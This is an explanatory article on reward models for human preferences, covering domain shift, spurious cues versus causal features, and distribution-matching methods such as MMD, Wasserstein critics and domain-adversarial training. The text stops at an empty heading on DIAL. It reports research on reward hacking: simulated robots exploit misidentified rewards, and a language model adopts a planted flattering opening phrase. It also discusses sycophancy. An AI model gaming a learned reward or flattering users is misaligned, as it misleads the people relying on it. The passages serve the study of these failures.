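# Does matching feature distributions recover the causal features behind human preferences?

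## How a reward model learns preferences, and what changes between domains

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. It learns to do this from records of which answers people preferred. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward model scores the language model's answers and training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as to recent machine learning. Developers also use reward models to compare one language model's answers with another's.

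Human preference data costs money to collect, so developers often collect it where it is cheap and then use the reward model elsewhere. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) gives the example of English, which has plenty of preference data, and languages such as Korean or Thai, which have little. The model may have learned to rely on a property that correlates with people's choices in the English data but has no correlation, or the opposite one, in the Korean data. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to make the reward model rely on what people actually cared about. One makes the model's internal features statistically similar in both domains. The other compares several labelled datasets and looks for features whose relation to the human choice is the same in all of them.

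### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^+$ for the chosen response and $y^-$ for the rejected one. The reward model turns a prompt and a response into a single number, $r(x,y)$. To get from two such numbers to a choice, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

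$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big),$$

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset.

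Suppose the model scores the chosen response at 2 and the rejected one at 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, so the model assigned a probability of 73% to the person's choice. The loss is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would have been 1.31. A model that gives both responses the same score assigns each a probability of 50%, so its loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$ whichever one the person chose.

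Scores of 102 and 101 would have produced the same loss, because the formula contains only the difference between them. Sun and Shen (2024) go further in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* and argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. The usual measure of a reward model is therefore its accuracy on pairs, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score.

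Inside, a reward model has two parts. Wu and Choudhury's design is typical: they take a pretrained language model, remove the final layer (the one that would predict the next word), and keep the vector of numbers underneath. That vector is the representation, $h(x,y)$. On top of it sits a scoring head, here just a list of weights $w$, one per component of the vector, so that $r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y)$. The predicted choice then depends on

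$$w\cdot\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big).$$

A component with the same value for both responses cancels. If both answers are in Korean, a component that records "this is Korean" cannot affect the choice by itself, though it may well affect how the network computes other components. Only differences within the pair can directly affect the choice. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call such differences a dataset's measurable preferences. If the two responses in every pair were equally formal, no amount of labelling would reveal whether people like formality.

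The loss does not depend on why a difference between two responses predicts the choice. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasizing environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than others, after controlling for length. Dislike of the environment is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the centre or on the left. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn a general penalty for the topic and apply it even to prompts that are about sustainability.

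Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes only the average loss on the pooled training data. A model trained this way uses any difference between the options that predicts the person's choice. Some of these differences are causal features, properties that would change the choice if they alone changed. Others are spurious cues, which correlate with the choice in the training data but don't cause it.

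### Three ways for domains to differ

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a language, a forum, or a type of task. The source domain has preference labels. The target domain is where the model will be used, and in the cases considered here it has prompts and responses but no preference labels. An environment is one of several labelled domains that an invariance method compares during training to find stable relations. For example, a method that matches distributions can use one English forum as its source domain, while an invariance method can use two English forums as environments.

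Every preference dataset comes from a three-step process, which Movva and colleagues write as a product of three distributions: prompts, response pairs given the prompt, and choices given the prompt and the pair. Any of the three can change between domains. The statistical literature classifies these changes slightly differently, using $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the label. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, gives a short version of the standard list.

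**Covariate shift** is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the source might contain legal questions and the target science questions, while people judge any given pair of answers by the same standard in both. The target inputs are unfamiliar to the model, but the rule it was trained to learn still applies.

**Label shift** is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. In labelled preference data, half the responses are always chosen, because every pair contains one chosen and one rejected response. But the share of good responses can vary in a pool of unlabelled single responses, which is the form of target data that Wu and Choudhury's method uses. If a weak language model wrote the target responses, most of them might be of the kind people reject, while each bad response still looks like a bad response from the source.

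**Concept drift**, or conditional shift, is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ itself: the same feature now bears a different relation to the choice. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes this as perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, since $P(Y\mid X)$ is exactly what a supervised model estimates. (The list defines concept drift with $P(X)$ held fixed. Real domains rarely oblige, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses "conditional shift" for any change in the relation between features and outcomes.)

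Preference data contain plenty of conditional shift. Movva and colleagues had a language model mark which response in each pair showed more of a given feature, for 10,000 pairs per dataset, and then estimated the feature's effect on the choice. Flippant jokes raised a response's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic collected on helpfulness and harmlessness. This reversal alone does not show whether a joke on Reddit is a spurious cue or something Reddit users want.

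Length shows the same kind of variation. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats each of six preference datasets as a domain. The chosen response is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in 34% of pairs in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A model that learned "longer is better" from the helpfulness data would get roughly two thirds of the RAIL pairs wrong.

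Le and colleagues trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a general helpfulness dataset. It reached 79% accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and 61% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The change of domain explains about 12 points of that 18-point drop, because the same network trained directly on Anthropic's data reached only 73% there. The remaining 6 points reflect that Anthropic's pairs are harder to predict. Averaged over all their source and target combinations, training on a different domain lowered accuracy by about 5 points. In one case it raised accuracy. A model trained on RAIL, a harmlessness dataset, scored 96% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another harmlessness dataset, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89%.

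These figures show that reward models often lose accuracy when the domain changes, but not that spurious cues cause the loss. Length, for example, can hardly explain the HelpSteer3 result, because the longer response wins about equally often in both datasets (56% and 59%). Le and colleagues point out that prompts, response styles and labelling policies all change together in their comparison, so the loss can't be attributed to any single factor. It is easier to see what a cue does on its own in a case where nothing else changes.

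### A numerical example

Suppose each pair contains one correct and one wrong response, and exactly one of the two carries a style cue, such as a fixed opening phrase. Annotators choose the correct response in 75% of pairs in every domain. The cue is on the chosen response in 90% of pairs in source A, 80% in source B and 10% in the target. Conditional on which response was chosen, correctness and the cue are independent. It is as if someone adds the phrase after the annotator has chosen, usually to the chosen response in the two sources and usually to the rejected one in the target, so the phrase cannot have caused the choice.

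Each pair has one correct response and one cue, so half of all responses are correct and half carry the cue in all three domains. The domains differ in how often the two features occur in the same response.

| | Source A | Source B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is the correct one | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Chosen response carries the cue | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Correct response carries the cue | 70% | 65% | 30% |
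| Accuracy of ordinary training on source A | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy of correctness alone | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The last two rows follow from a short calculation. For every 1,000 pairs from source A, the chosen response is correct with the cue in 675, correct without it in 75, wrong with it in 225, and wrong without it in 25. In 300 of these pairs (75 + 225), one response is correct and the other has the cue. Annotators chose the wrong response with the cue in 225 of those 300. A model trained only to predict the recorded choices should therefore favor the response with the cue in such pairs.

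The Bradley-Terry loss leads to exactly that. Give the model a representation with two components, one for correctness and one for the cue, each 1 if present and 0 if not. The weights that minimize the average loss on source A are the log-odds of each feature:

$$w_{\text{correct}}=\log\frac{0.75}{0.25}\approx 1.10,\qquad w_{\text{cue}}=\log\frac{0.90}{0.10}\approx 2.20.$$

A wrong response with the cue scores 2.20 and a correct response without it scores 1.10. The difference is 1.10, and $\sigma(1.10)=0.75$, which matches the 225 pairs out of 300. So the model always prefers the response with the cue, even when only the other response is correct. It is right in 90% of pairs in source A and in 10% of pairs in the target. Its average loss rises from 0.28 in source A to 1.70 in the target, far worse than the 0.69 of a coin flip. A model that used correctness alone would have a loss of 0.56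 in every domain.

More data from source A would not help, because the calculation already uses exact probabilities, as if the dataset were infinite. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studies the same effect in direct preference optimization, which applies the logistic loss to the language model itself and skips the separate reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory as two channels. Either the cue predicts the winner directly, so that the average difference in the cue between chosen and rejected responses is not zero, or the cue correlates with the features that matter and gains some of their predictive power. Both channels are present in source A's distribution. The average cue difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0.5 for correctness, and the average product of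 the two differences is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Adding source B does not help either, at least under ordinary training. If half the pairs come from each source, the chosen response has the cue in 85% of the pool, and the cue's weight falls to $\log(0.85/0.15)\approx 1.73$. This is still above correctness's weight of 1.10, so the model ranks the response with the cue higher every time and still scores 10% on the target. The ranking would change only if the cue's share in the pool fell below 75%, the share for correctness. Pooling also removes the only visible sign of trouble, that the cue's reliability differs between A and B while correctness is equally reliable in both.

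The set-up is artificial, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tested something close to it on a real language model. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the chosen response with 80% probability and to the start of the rejected response otherwise. Then they trained an ordinary reward model on the pairs and used it to train a language model. For 93% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. The language model had probably picked up some of this tendency before the reward model was used, because it was first trained to imitate the chosen responses, most of which began with the phrase. Training with the reward model did not remove the tendency.

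Giving up the cue lowers accuracy in source A, where correctness alone scores 75% and the cue scores 90%, so anyone who tests only on source A will conclude that the model with the cue is better. Correctness is not the most accurate rule in the target either, because a model with access to labels there could score 90% by always preferring the response without the cue. The advantage of correctness is that its relation to the choice is the same in every domain. A developer with no target labels has no direct way to learn that the cue has reversed.

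Such a developer can still use unlabelled target responses to learn how often the features occur together. In the target, the correct response carries the cue in 30% of pairs, down from 70% in source A. But the unlabelled responses do not show which response people chose, and no component of a real network is labelled "correctness" or "cue". Can a method using labelled source data and unlabelled target data find correctness and drop the cue?

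## What counts as a causal feature of a preference

The numerical example was built so that correctness caused the choice and the opening phrase did not. With real preference data, we can't assume in advance which features are causal. A developer who wants a method to find them needs to know what makes a feature causal and how to identify one.

### Seeing a cue and adding a cue

A structural causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each one. The equation sets the variable's value from its direct causes plus chance. Drawing an arrow from every cause to its effect gives a graph, which for the example is

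$$\text{correctness} \rightarrow \text{choice} \rightarrow \text{cue}.$$

Each pair has a response 1 and a response 2. $C$ is the number of the correct response, $Y$ the number of the chosen one, and $S$ the number of the one that contains the phrase. A fair coin flip determines $C$. Then $Y$ equals $C$ with probability 0.75, and $S$ equals $Y$ with a probability that depends on the domain (0.90 in source A).

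An intervention, written $do(S=1)$, replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations alone. Here it means putting the phrase on response 1 whatever the annotator thinks of that response. In source A,

$$P(Y=1\mid S=1)=0.90,\qquad P(Y=1\mid do(S=1))=0.50.$$

Seeing the phrase on response 1 is evidence that the annotator chose response 1, but adding the phrase there has no effect on the choice. In the target domain, the probability that the annotator chose response 1 drops to 0.10 when the phrase is observed on it, and is still 0.50 when the phrase is added by intervention. For correctness, the observational and interventional probabilities are both 0.75 in every domain. In this sense, correctness is a causal feature and the phrase is a spurious cue.

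The pairs in source A aren't enough to establish this graph, because a model with every arrow reversed produces exactly the same frequencies. In the reversed model, a coin flip decides which response carries the phrase, the annotator chooses that response with probability 0.90, and the chosen response is then correct with probability 0.75. The phrase causes the choice in this model. Ruling it out requires outside knowledge, in this case that a response is correct or incorrect before anyone chooses it.

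Annotators normally read finished text, so in most datasets a style cue can't be an effect of the choice. It more likely shares a cause with the choice. For example, a stronger language model may have written one of the two responses, and that model may make fewer errors and use more bullet points. With this causal structure, bullet points add no information about the choice once the reward model has measured everything that directly affects it. They help only as a stand-in for something the reward model has missed or measured badly.

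### When recorded choices reveal causes

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which preference data support causal conclusions. It treats each labelled pair as an experiment, with the texts as the treatment and the choice as the outcome. The potential choice $L(x;y_1,y_2)$ is the choice a person would make if shown prompt $x$ and responses $(y_1,y_2)$. The dataset records it only for the prompt and responses the person actually saw.

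They start from three assumptions. *Consistency* means that the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the pair on the screen. *Unconfoundedness* means that the texts people see are independent of their potential choices. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing. Together these give

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x;y_1,y_2)]=\mathbb{E}[L\mid x,y_1,y_2],$$

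so the observed frequency of a choice equals the frequency that an intervention would produce.

Positivity cannot realistically hold for whole texts because almost no text appears twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace it with two assumptions about features. *Latent sufficiency* means that some set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the person's reward. *Latent positivity* means that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing. A model can then predict the choice for a new pair of texts from earlier pairs with the same features.

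In the numerical example, every combination of correctness and phrase occurs, so latent positivity holds, but unconfoundedness fails because the position of the phrase depends on the choice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give a more realistic case, in which medical experts ask niche questions, get answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. The data then make jargon look more popular than it would be with a random reader. Latent positivity can fail too. If professional questions nearly always get formal answers, the data contain little evidence of how people would react to an informal one.

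These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that data from several environments may allow weaker ones. But satisfying them does not guarantee a good model, at least with a finite dataset. In one experiment, they generated choices from a known formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters, and varied how strongly the two features correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Both features were causes of the choices, so the model erred by weighting them wrongly, not by relying on an irrelevant feature.

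Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found much larger failures with simulated robots. They wrote the true reward function, so they knew every cause of the preferences. They used it to label pairs of robot movements, trained a reward network on 52,326 labelled pairs, and trained a robot to maximize the learned reward.

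| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failing robot scored higher than the successful one under the learned reward function, so poor training of the robot does not explain these results. In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller *signed* difference between spoon and mouth, whereas the true reward used the distance. These measures agree in front of the face, but past the mouth the signed difference keeps falling while the distance grows, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, speed correlated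 slightly with reward in the training data, so the network learned to reward speed, and the robot folded its arm and spun.

Hiding a cause from the network also reduced performance. When the network could not observe the food, feeding success fell from 97% to 4%, and the network used a joint angle and other variables with no bearing on the reward as stand-ins. The task was still possible without the food data, since a robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time.

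The experiment used small networks with synthetic labels, and the shift came from the robot's own training rather than from a new forum or language. The same thing can still happen when a developer trains a language model against a reward model, and the experiment shows that high test accuracy proves little about causes.

### Causes that people would not endorse

Even if a developer could identify every cause of the annotators' choices, some of those causes would be unwelcome. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites the classic finding that "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead people to different choices, though the information is identical. The wording is a cause by any interventional test, but few people who saw both versions side by side would say that it should count.

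A feature is *endorsed* if the person would still want it to count after checking the facts and thinking it over. Choices alone don't show which features are endorsed. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking whether people answer consistently over time and across equivalent wordings. In the preference data they studied, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency is only a rough guide, because an irrelevant feature could sway a person the same way every time.

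An endorsed feature can also fail to cause the choice, because people can't respond to what they can't detect. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical cases, found that the answers people preferred tended to do worse on safety-critical ratings. Presumably everyone involved wanted safe answers, but a method that recovers the causes of those choices will not recover safety.

It also matters whose endorsement counts. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 points, often in favor of a toxic alternative. A user who asked for toxic content and got it may well stand by the vote, but the developer objects. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 such pairs, which raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%. In doing so they decided which preferences the model should learn, a choice that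 causal analysis could not have settled.

**Flattery** is the standard example of a cause that people wouldn't endorse, but the evidence that it causes their choices is weaker than commonly assumed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict human choices from those ratings. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. This is a correlation that controls for the other measured features, and any quality missing from the 23 could account for part of it.

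Sharma and colleagues also had crowd-workers compare responses to 266 common misconceptions, where one response corrected the misconception and the other agreed with it. The agreeing response was the one a preference model rated most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. People tended to choose the truthful response, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Because the crowd-workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and had no internet access, the experiment mostly measured whether people can spot a well-written falsehood.

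A cleaner test changes the flattery and tries to hold everything else fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses so that they exaggerated one feature, and then to rewrite them again without it. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They chose the flattering version about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. On average, flattery had almost no effect on people's choices, but here too they were reading flattery aimed at somebody else.

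People who vote on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) judge responses to their own questions, and their votes differ from those in other preference datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the chosen response was the more agreeable one with how often it was the less agreeable one. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena. It led by 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, where crowd-workers choose as if they had written the request, and trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The comparison is observational and the three datasets differ in many other ways, so it can't establish whether the gap is largest on Chatbot Arena because the voters are the ones being flattered.

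Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that people favored agreement when the user's claim was *valid*, by about 14 points for factual claims in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's data. Agreeing with a valid claim is correct, so a reward model trained on these choices could learn to reward agreement in general, even though people based the choices entirely on correctness.

**Length** is harder to test, because there's no way to change the length of a response and nothing else. A longer response contains either more information or more padding, and people may want the first and dislike the second. *Preferred, Not Safer* found that winning responses were systematically longer, but the extra length could have been either. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but acknowledges that people often favor detailed answers and sometimes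 ask for long ones. If a user asks for 800 words, length is an endorsed cause of the choice.

Lists provide the best evidence that presentation causes choices. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared list-formatted responses with plain versions, reward models preferred the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people did so at about the same rate. In a sample of ordinary training data where only one of the two responses had a list, people had chosen that response only 65.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when it is the only difference. For jargon, however, the preference was weaker in the edited pairs than in the training data. An observed correlation can evidently underestimate or overestimate the effect of an edit.

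### Causes that change with the domain

A feature is *stable* if its relation to the choice is the same in every domain considered. Invariance methods are used to find stable features, but stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to be a cause.

Stability across sources isn't sufficient because a spurious cue can be stable by accident. If the opening phrase had appeared in the chosen response in 90% of pairs in source B, as it did in source A, it would have looked as stable as correctness, and the change in the target would have been just as unexpected.

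A feature can cause preferences without having a stable relation to them. Suppose experts choose the more technical of two answers 80% of the time and everyone else does so 30% of the time. On a medical forum where 60% of annotators are experts, the technical answer wins 60% of pairs ($0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.3$). On a general forum with 10% experts, it wins 35%. Technical language causes the choice on both forums, and each group's preferences stay the same, but the overall preference for technical answers reverses. A method that keeps only stable features would discard this one.

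The same goes for formal tone, whose effect should depend on the domain because people may want it in legal advice but not in a simple explanation. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena users strongly prefer an informal tone, while in PRISM, a dataset of conversations on contentious topics, a dislike of informality was the largest effect they measured. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that annotators in two datasets preferred polite responses but that Arena users did not appear to. These differences could reflect the topics, the annotators or the instructions.

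One solution is to require that a feature's effect be stable given more information. The effect of formality may be constant for a given type of request, which the model can usually infer from the prompt. Expertise is harder to account for because most datasets don't record it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such missing information hidden context. It found that ordinary training with hidden context gives each response roughly its Borda count, a voting score based on how often the response beats the alternatives, so the scores depend on whose preferences were collected.

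Recording the information doesn't always help, either. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated one group of annotators who judged helpfulness and wrote ordinary requests, and another who judged harmlessness and wrote requests designed to elicit harm. They gave the reward model the goal that applied to each pair. When the goal always matched the type of request in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on mismatched pairs. The models had no training examples of a helpfulness judgment on a harmful request to learn from.

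### What "recover" could mean

Recovering the causal features could mean naming them, predicting choices well in the target, or giving a response the same score when only a cue in it changes. A method can do one of these without the others. The table shows how five reward models for the numerical example do on the last two. Each model has one weight for correctness and one for the phrase.

| Reward model | Weights (correctness, phrase) | Accuracy in the target | Change in score when the phrase is added |
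|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on source A | 1.10, 2.20 | 10% | +2.20 |
| Correctness alone | 1.10, 0 | 75% | 0 |
| Correctness with some weight left on the phrase | 1.10, 0.50 | 75% | +0.50 |
| Ordinary training with target labels | 1.10, −2.20 | 90% | −2.20 |
| Same score for every response | 0, 0 | 50% | 0 |

The most accurate model in the target relies on the phrase as heavily as the least accurate one, but with the opposite sign. The model that gives every response the same score passes the editing test perfectly, but it is useless because it cannot rank responses.

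The model with a weight of 0.50 left on the phrase is the most misleading of the five. It always ranks the correct response first, so it is as accurate in every domain as a model that scores correctness alone. It also passes a weaker version of the editing test. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) counts a model as unstable on a pair if some edit keeps the substance of the responses and the person's ranking but reverses the model's ranking. Adding the phrase to a wrong response raises its score to 0.50, still below the correct response's 1.10, so the ranking doesn't reverse. Yet a language model trained against these scores earns an extra 0.50 every time it opens with the phrase, so training would encourage it to do so. A stricter test requires the score itself to stay the same, which is close to what researchers call counterfactual invariance.

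Naming the causal features does not ensure that a model uses them correctly. The model from ordinary training on source A has a component that records correctness exactly, which an analyst would find by inspecting the model, yet the model still fails in the target. Even a complete and accurate list of causes may not be enough to get the reward right. When Tien and colleagues removed the non-causal features from their reward networks, the reaching robot improved drastically but the feeding robot did not. The feeding network had learned the wrong function of the spoon's position relative to the mouth, even though that position was a cause of the preference.

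The tests also require different evidence. Measuring accuracy in the target requires labels from the target. The editing test requires no new labels, only a cue to edit and a reason to think people don't care about that cue. Confirming that a named feature is a cause requires changing it and asking people to choose again, or defending assumptions like Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's.

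## How distribution matching is applied to reward models

A developer who has preference labels in the source domain but only unlabelled text from the target domain can try marginal matching. The developer trains the reward model on the source preferences and adds a penalty when the model's representations of source and target responses have different distributions. Training is meant to remove features whose distributions differ between the domains, because they raise the penalty, and keep features that people care about, because they lower the preference loss.

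The representation $h(x,y)$ has distribution $P$ over source responses and $Q$ over target responses. The match is complete when $P=Q$. In practice, training reduces some measure of the distance between $P$ and $Q$, so it can only remove differences that affect that measure.

### Three distances between domains

The three common measures are a domain classifier's success, maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance. All of them compare averages. Take a function $f$ that turns a representation into a number, average it over the source and over the target, and subtract. If $P$ and $Q$ are equal, the difference is zero for every $f$. The distance is the largest difference that any function in some allowed set $\mathcal F$ can produce:

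$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big|\mathbb E_{P}[f(h)]-\mathbb E_{Q}[f(h)]\big|.$$

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) shows that several well-known distances have this form and differ only in the choice of $\mathcal F$. It also proves that each distance is the negative of the lowest risk that a classifier restricted to $\mathcal F$ can reach when telling $P$ from $Q$. A large distance therefore means that some function in $\mathcal F$ separates the domains well.

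The most direct version is to train a classifier to guess which domain a representation came from. If the classifier is wrong on a share $\epsilon$ of held-out examples, half of them from each domain, the distance is

$$2(1-2\epsilon).$$

The proxy A-distance is 0 when a classifier tells the two distributions apart no better than a coin flip, and 2 when it is always right. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, take this measure from earlier theoretical work on domain adaptation. The value depends on the classifier as well as the data, since a more flexible classifier may find differences that a simple one misses.

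*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs no trained classifier. It uses a kernel $k(a,b)$, a similarity score for two vectors, which for the popular Gaussian kernel is 1 when they are identical and close to 0 when they are far apart. Its square is the average similarity within the source, plus the average similarity within the target, minus twice the average similarity across the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(h,h')]+\mathbb E[k(g,g')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(h,g)],$$

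where $h,h'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $g,g'$ are independent draws from $Q$. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate this from samples. *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) added an MMD penalty to the last layers of an image classifier, on the grounds that early layers compute general features and late ones are specific to the task. Wang and colleagues put an MMD penalty in a reward model, though they used it to compare responses with different amounts of a named cue, such as length, rather than responses from two domains.

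The *Wasserstein distance* is the least work needed to turn $P$ into $Q$, where moving a share $m$ of the responses a distance $d$ takes $m\times d$ work. It also fits the formula above when the allowed functions are the 1-Lipschitz ones, meaning that $f(a)$ and $f(b)$ never differ by more than the distance between $a$ and $b$. *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) uses this version.

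The choice matters in the numerical example, where the two components represent correctness and the opening phrase. Each feature occurs in half of all responses in every domain, but responses with both features or neither make up 70% of source A and 30% of the target.

| Distance between source A and the target | Value |
|---|---|
| Domain classifier, any rule allowed | 0.80 |
| Domain classifier, linear rules only | 0.40 |
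| Wasserstein distance | 0.40 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 0.16 |
| MMD with a linear kernel | 0 |

The best domain classifier labels a response "source" when it has both features or neither. It is wrong 30% of the time, which gives $2(1-0.6)=0.80$. The Wasserstein distance is 0.40 because turning one distribution into the other means changing one feature in 40% of the responses, and each change counts as a distance of 1. For the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\lVert a-b\rVert^2/2}$, the average similarity is 0.651 within each domain and 0.639 across them. The linear kernel compares only the average of each component, which is 0.5 in both domains, so it measures no difference. The other four values are on different scales and can't be meaningfully ranked. A representation that kept either feature alone would score zero in every row.

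### Adversarial adaptation

MMD can be computed directly from samples, but the other two distances require a search for the best function $f$. Adversarial adaptation does this search by training a second network alongside the one that produces the representation. The second network learns to detect differences between the domains, and the first learns to remove them from its representation.

Ganin and colleagues' domain-adversarial network, the early standard version, has three parts. Representation layers with weights $\theta$ turn an input into a vector. A label predictor with weights $\phi$ uses the vector to predict the label, and a domain classifier with weights $\psi$ uses the same vector to predict the domain. Training solves

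$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\,\max_{\psi}\;L_{\text{label}}(\theta,\phi)-\lambda L_{\text{domain}}(\theta,\psi),$$

where each $L$ is an ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets how much the matching counts. The label loss uses only source examples, because the target has no labels. The domain loss uses both, since the developer always knows which dataset an example came from.

Each training step updates the label predictor to lower the label loss and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss. It updates the representation layers to lower the label loss and *raise* the domain loss. To do this, Ganin and colleagues insert a "gradient reversal layer" between the representation and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the vector unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. Suppose one component of the vector tends to be high for target examples,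 and the domain classifier learns to use it. Ordinary training would make that component even more informative about the domain, but the flipped gradient makes it less informative. Standard training software can run the whole procedure.

One illustration of the method uses source data that form two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target is the same shape rotated by 35 degrees, with no labels. An ordinary network classified the source correctly but made mistakes on the target, while the adversarial network classified every point in both correctly. Each point kept its class when rotated, so aligning the two shapes well also aligned the classes.

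Ganin and colleagues also require, based on the theory, that the domain classifier be able to represent every rule the label predictor can. Otherwise the label predictor might rely on a difference that the domain classifier cannot detect.

Adversarial training with a domain classifier gives the representation layers little signal when the domains start far apart. Suppose all source representations are at 0 on a line and all target representations are at 3. A classifier separates them perfectly, so its error $\epsilon$ is 0 and the distance $2(1-2\epsilon)$ is 2. If the target moves to 2, the classifier is still perfect and the distance is still 2. The classification loss used in training is almost as flat. The Wasserstein distance falls from 3 to 2, so it does provide a signal.

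Shen and colleagues therefore replaced the domain classifier with a critic, a network that gives each representation a score. They estimate the Wasserstein distance between source and target as the difference between the critic's average scores on each. They train the critic for several steps before each update to the representation layers, so that the update uses a reasonably good estimate.

The estimate is meaningless without the 1-Lipschitz limit, because a critic could double the apparent distance by doubling its scores. An earlier method enforced this limit by keeping every weight in the critic within a small range. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) found that this produced critics that were too simple and gradients that exploded or vanished. The paper proposed a gradient penalty instead, which pushes the length of the critic's gradient towards 1.

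"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" penalizes the critic's gradient at random points on straight lines between a sample from one distribution and a sample from the other. Enforcing the gradient limit everywhere is impractical, and the paper proves that an ideal critic has a gradient of length 1 along the lines that join points matched by optimal transport. The paper applies the method to image generation, where the critic compares generated images with real ones. Of 200 randomly chosen network designs, 147 reached a middling quality threshold only with the penalized critic, and none did so only with the standard adversarial loss.

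### How DIAL works

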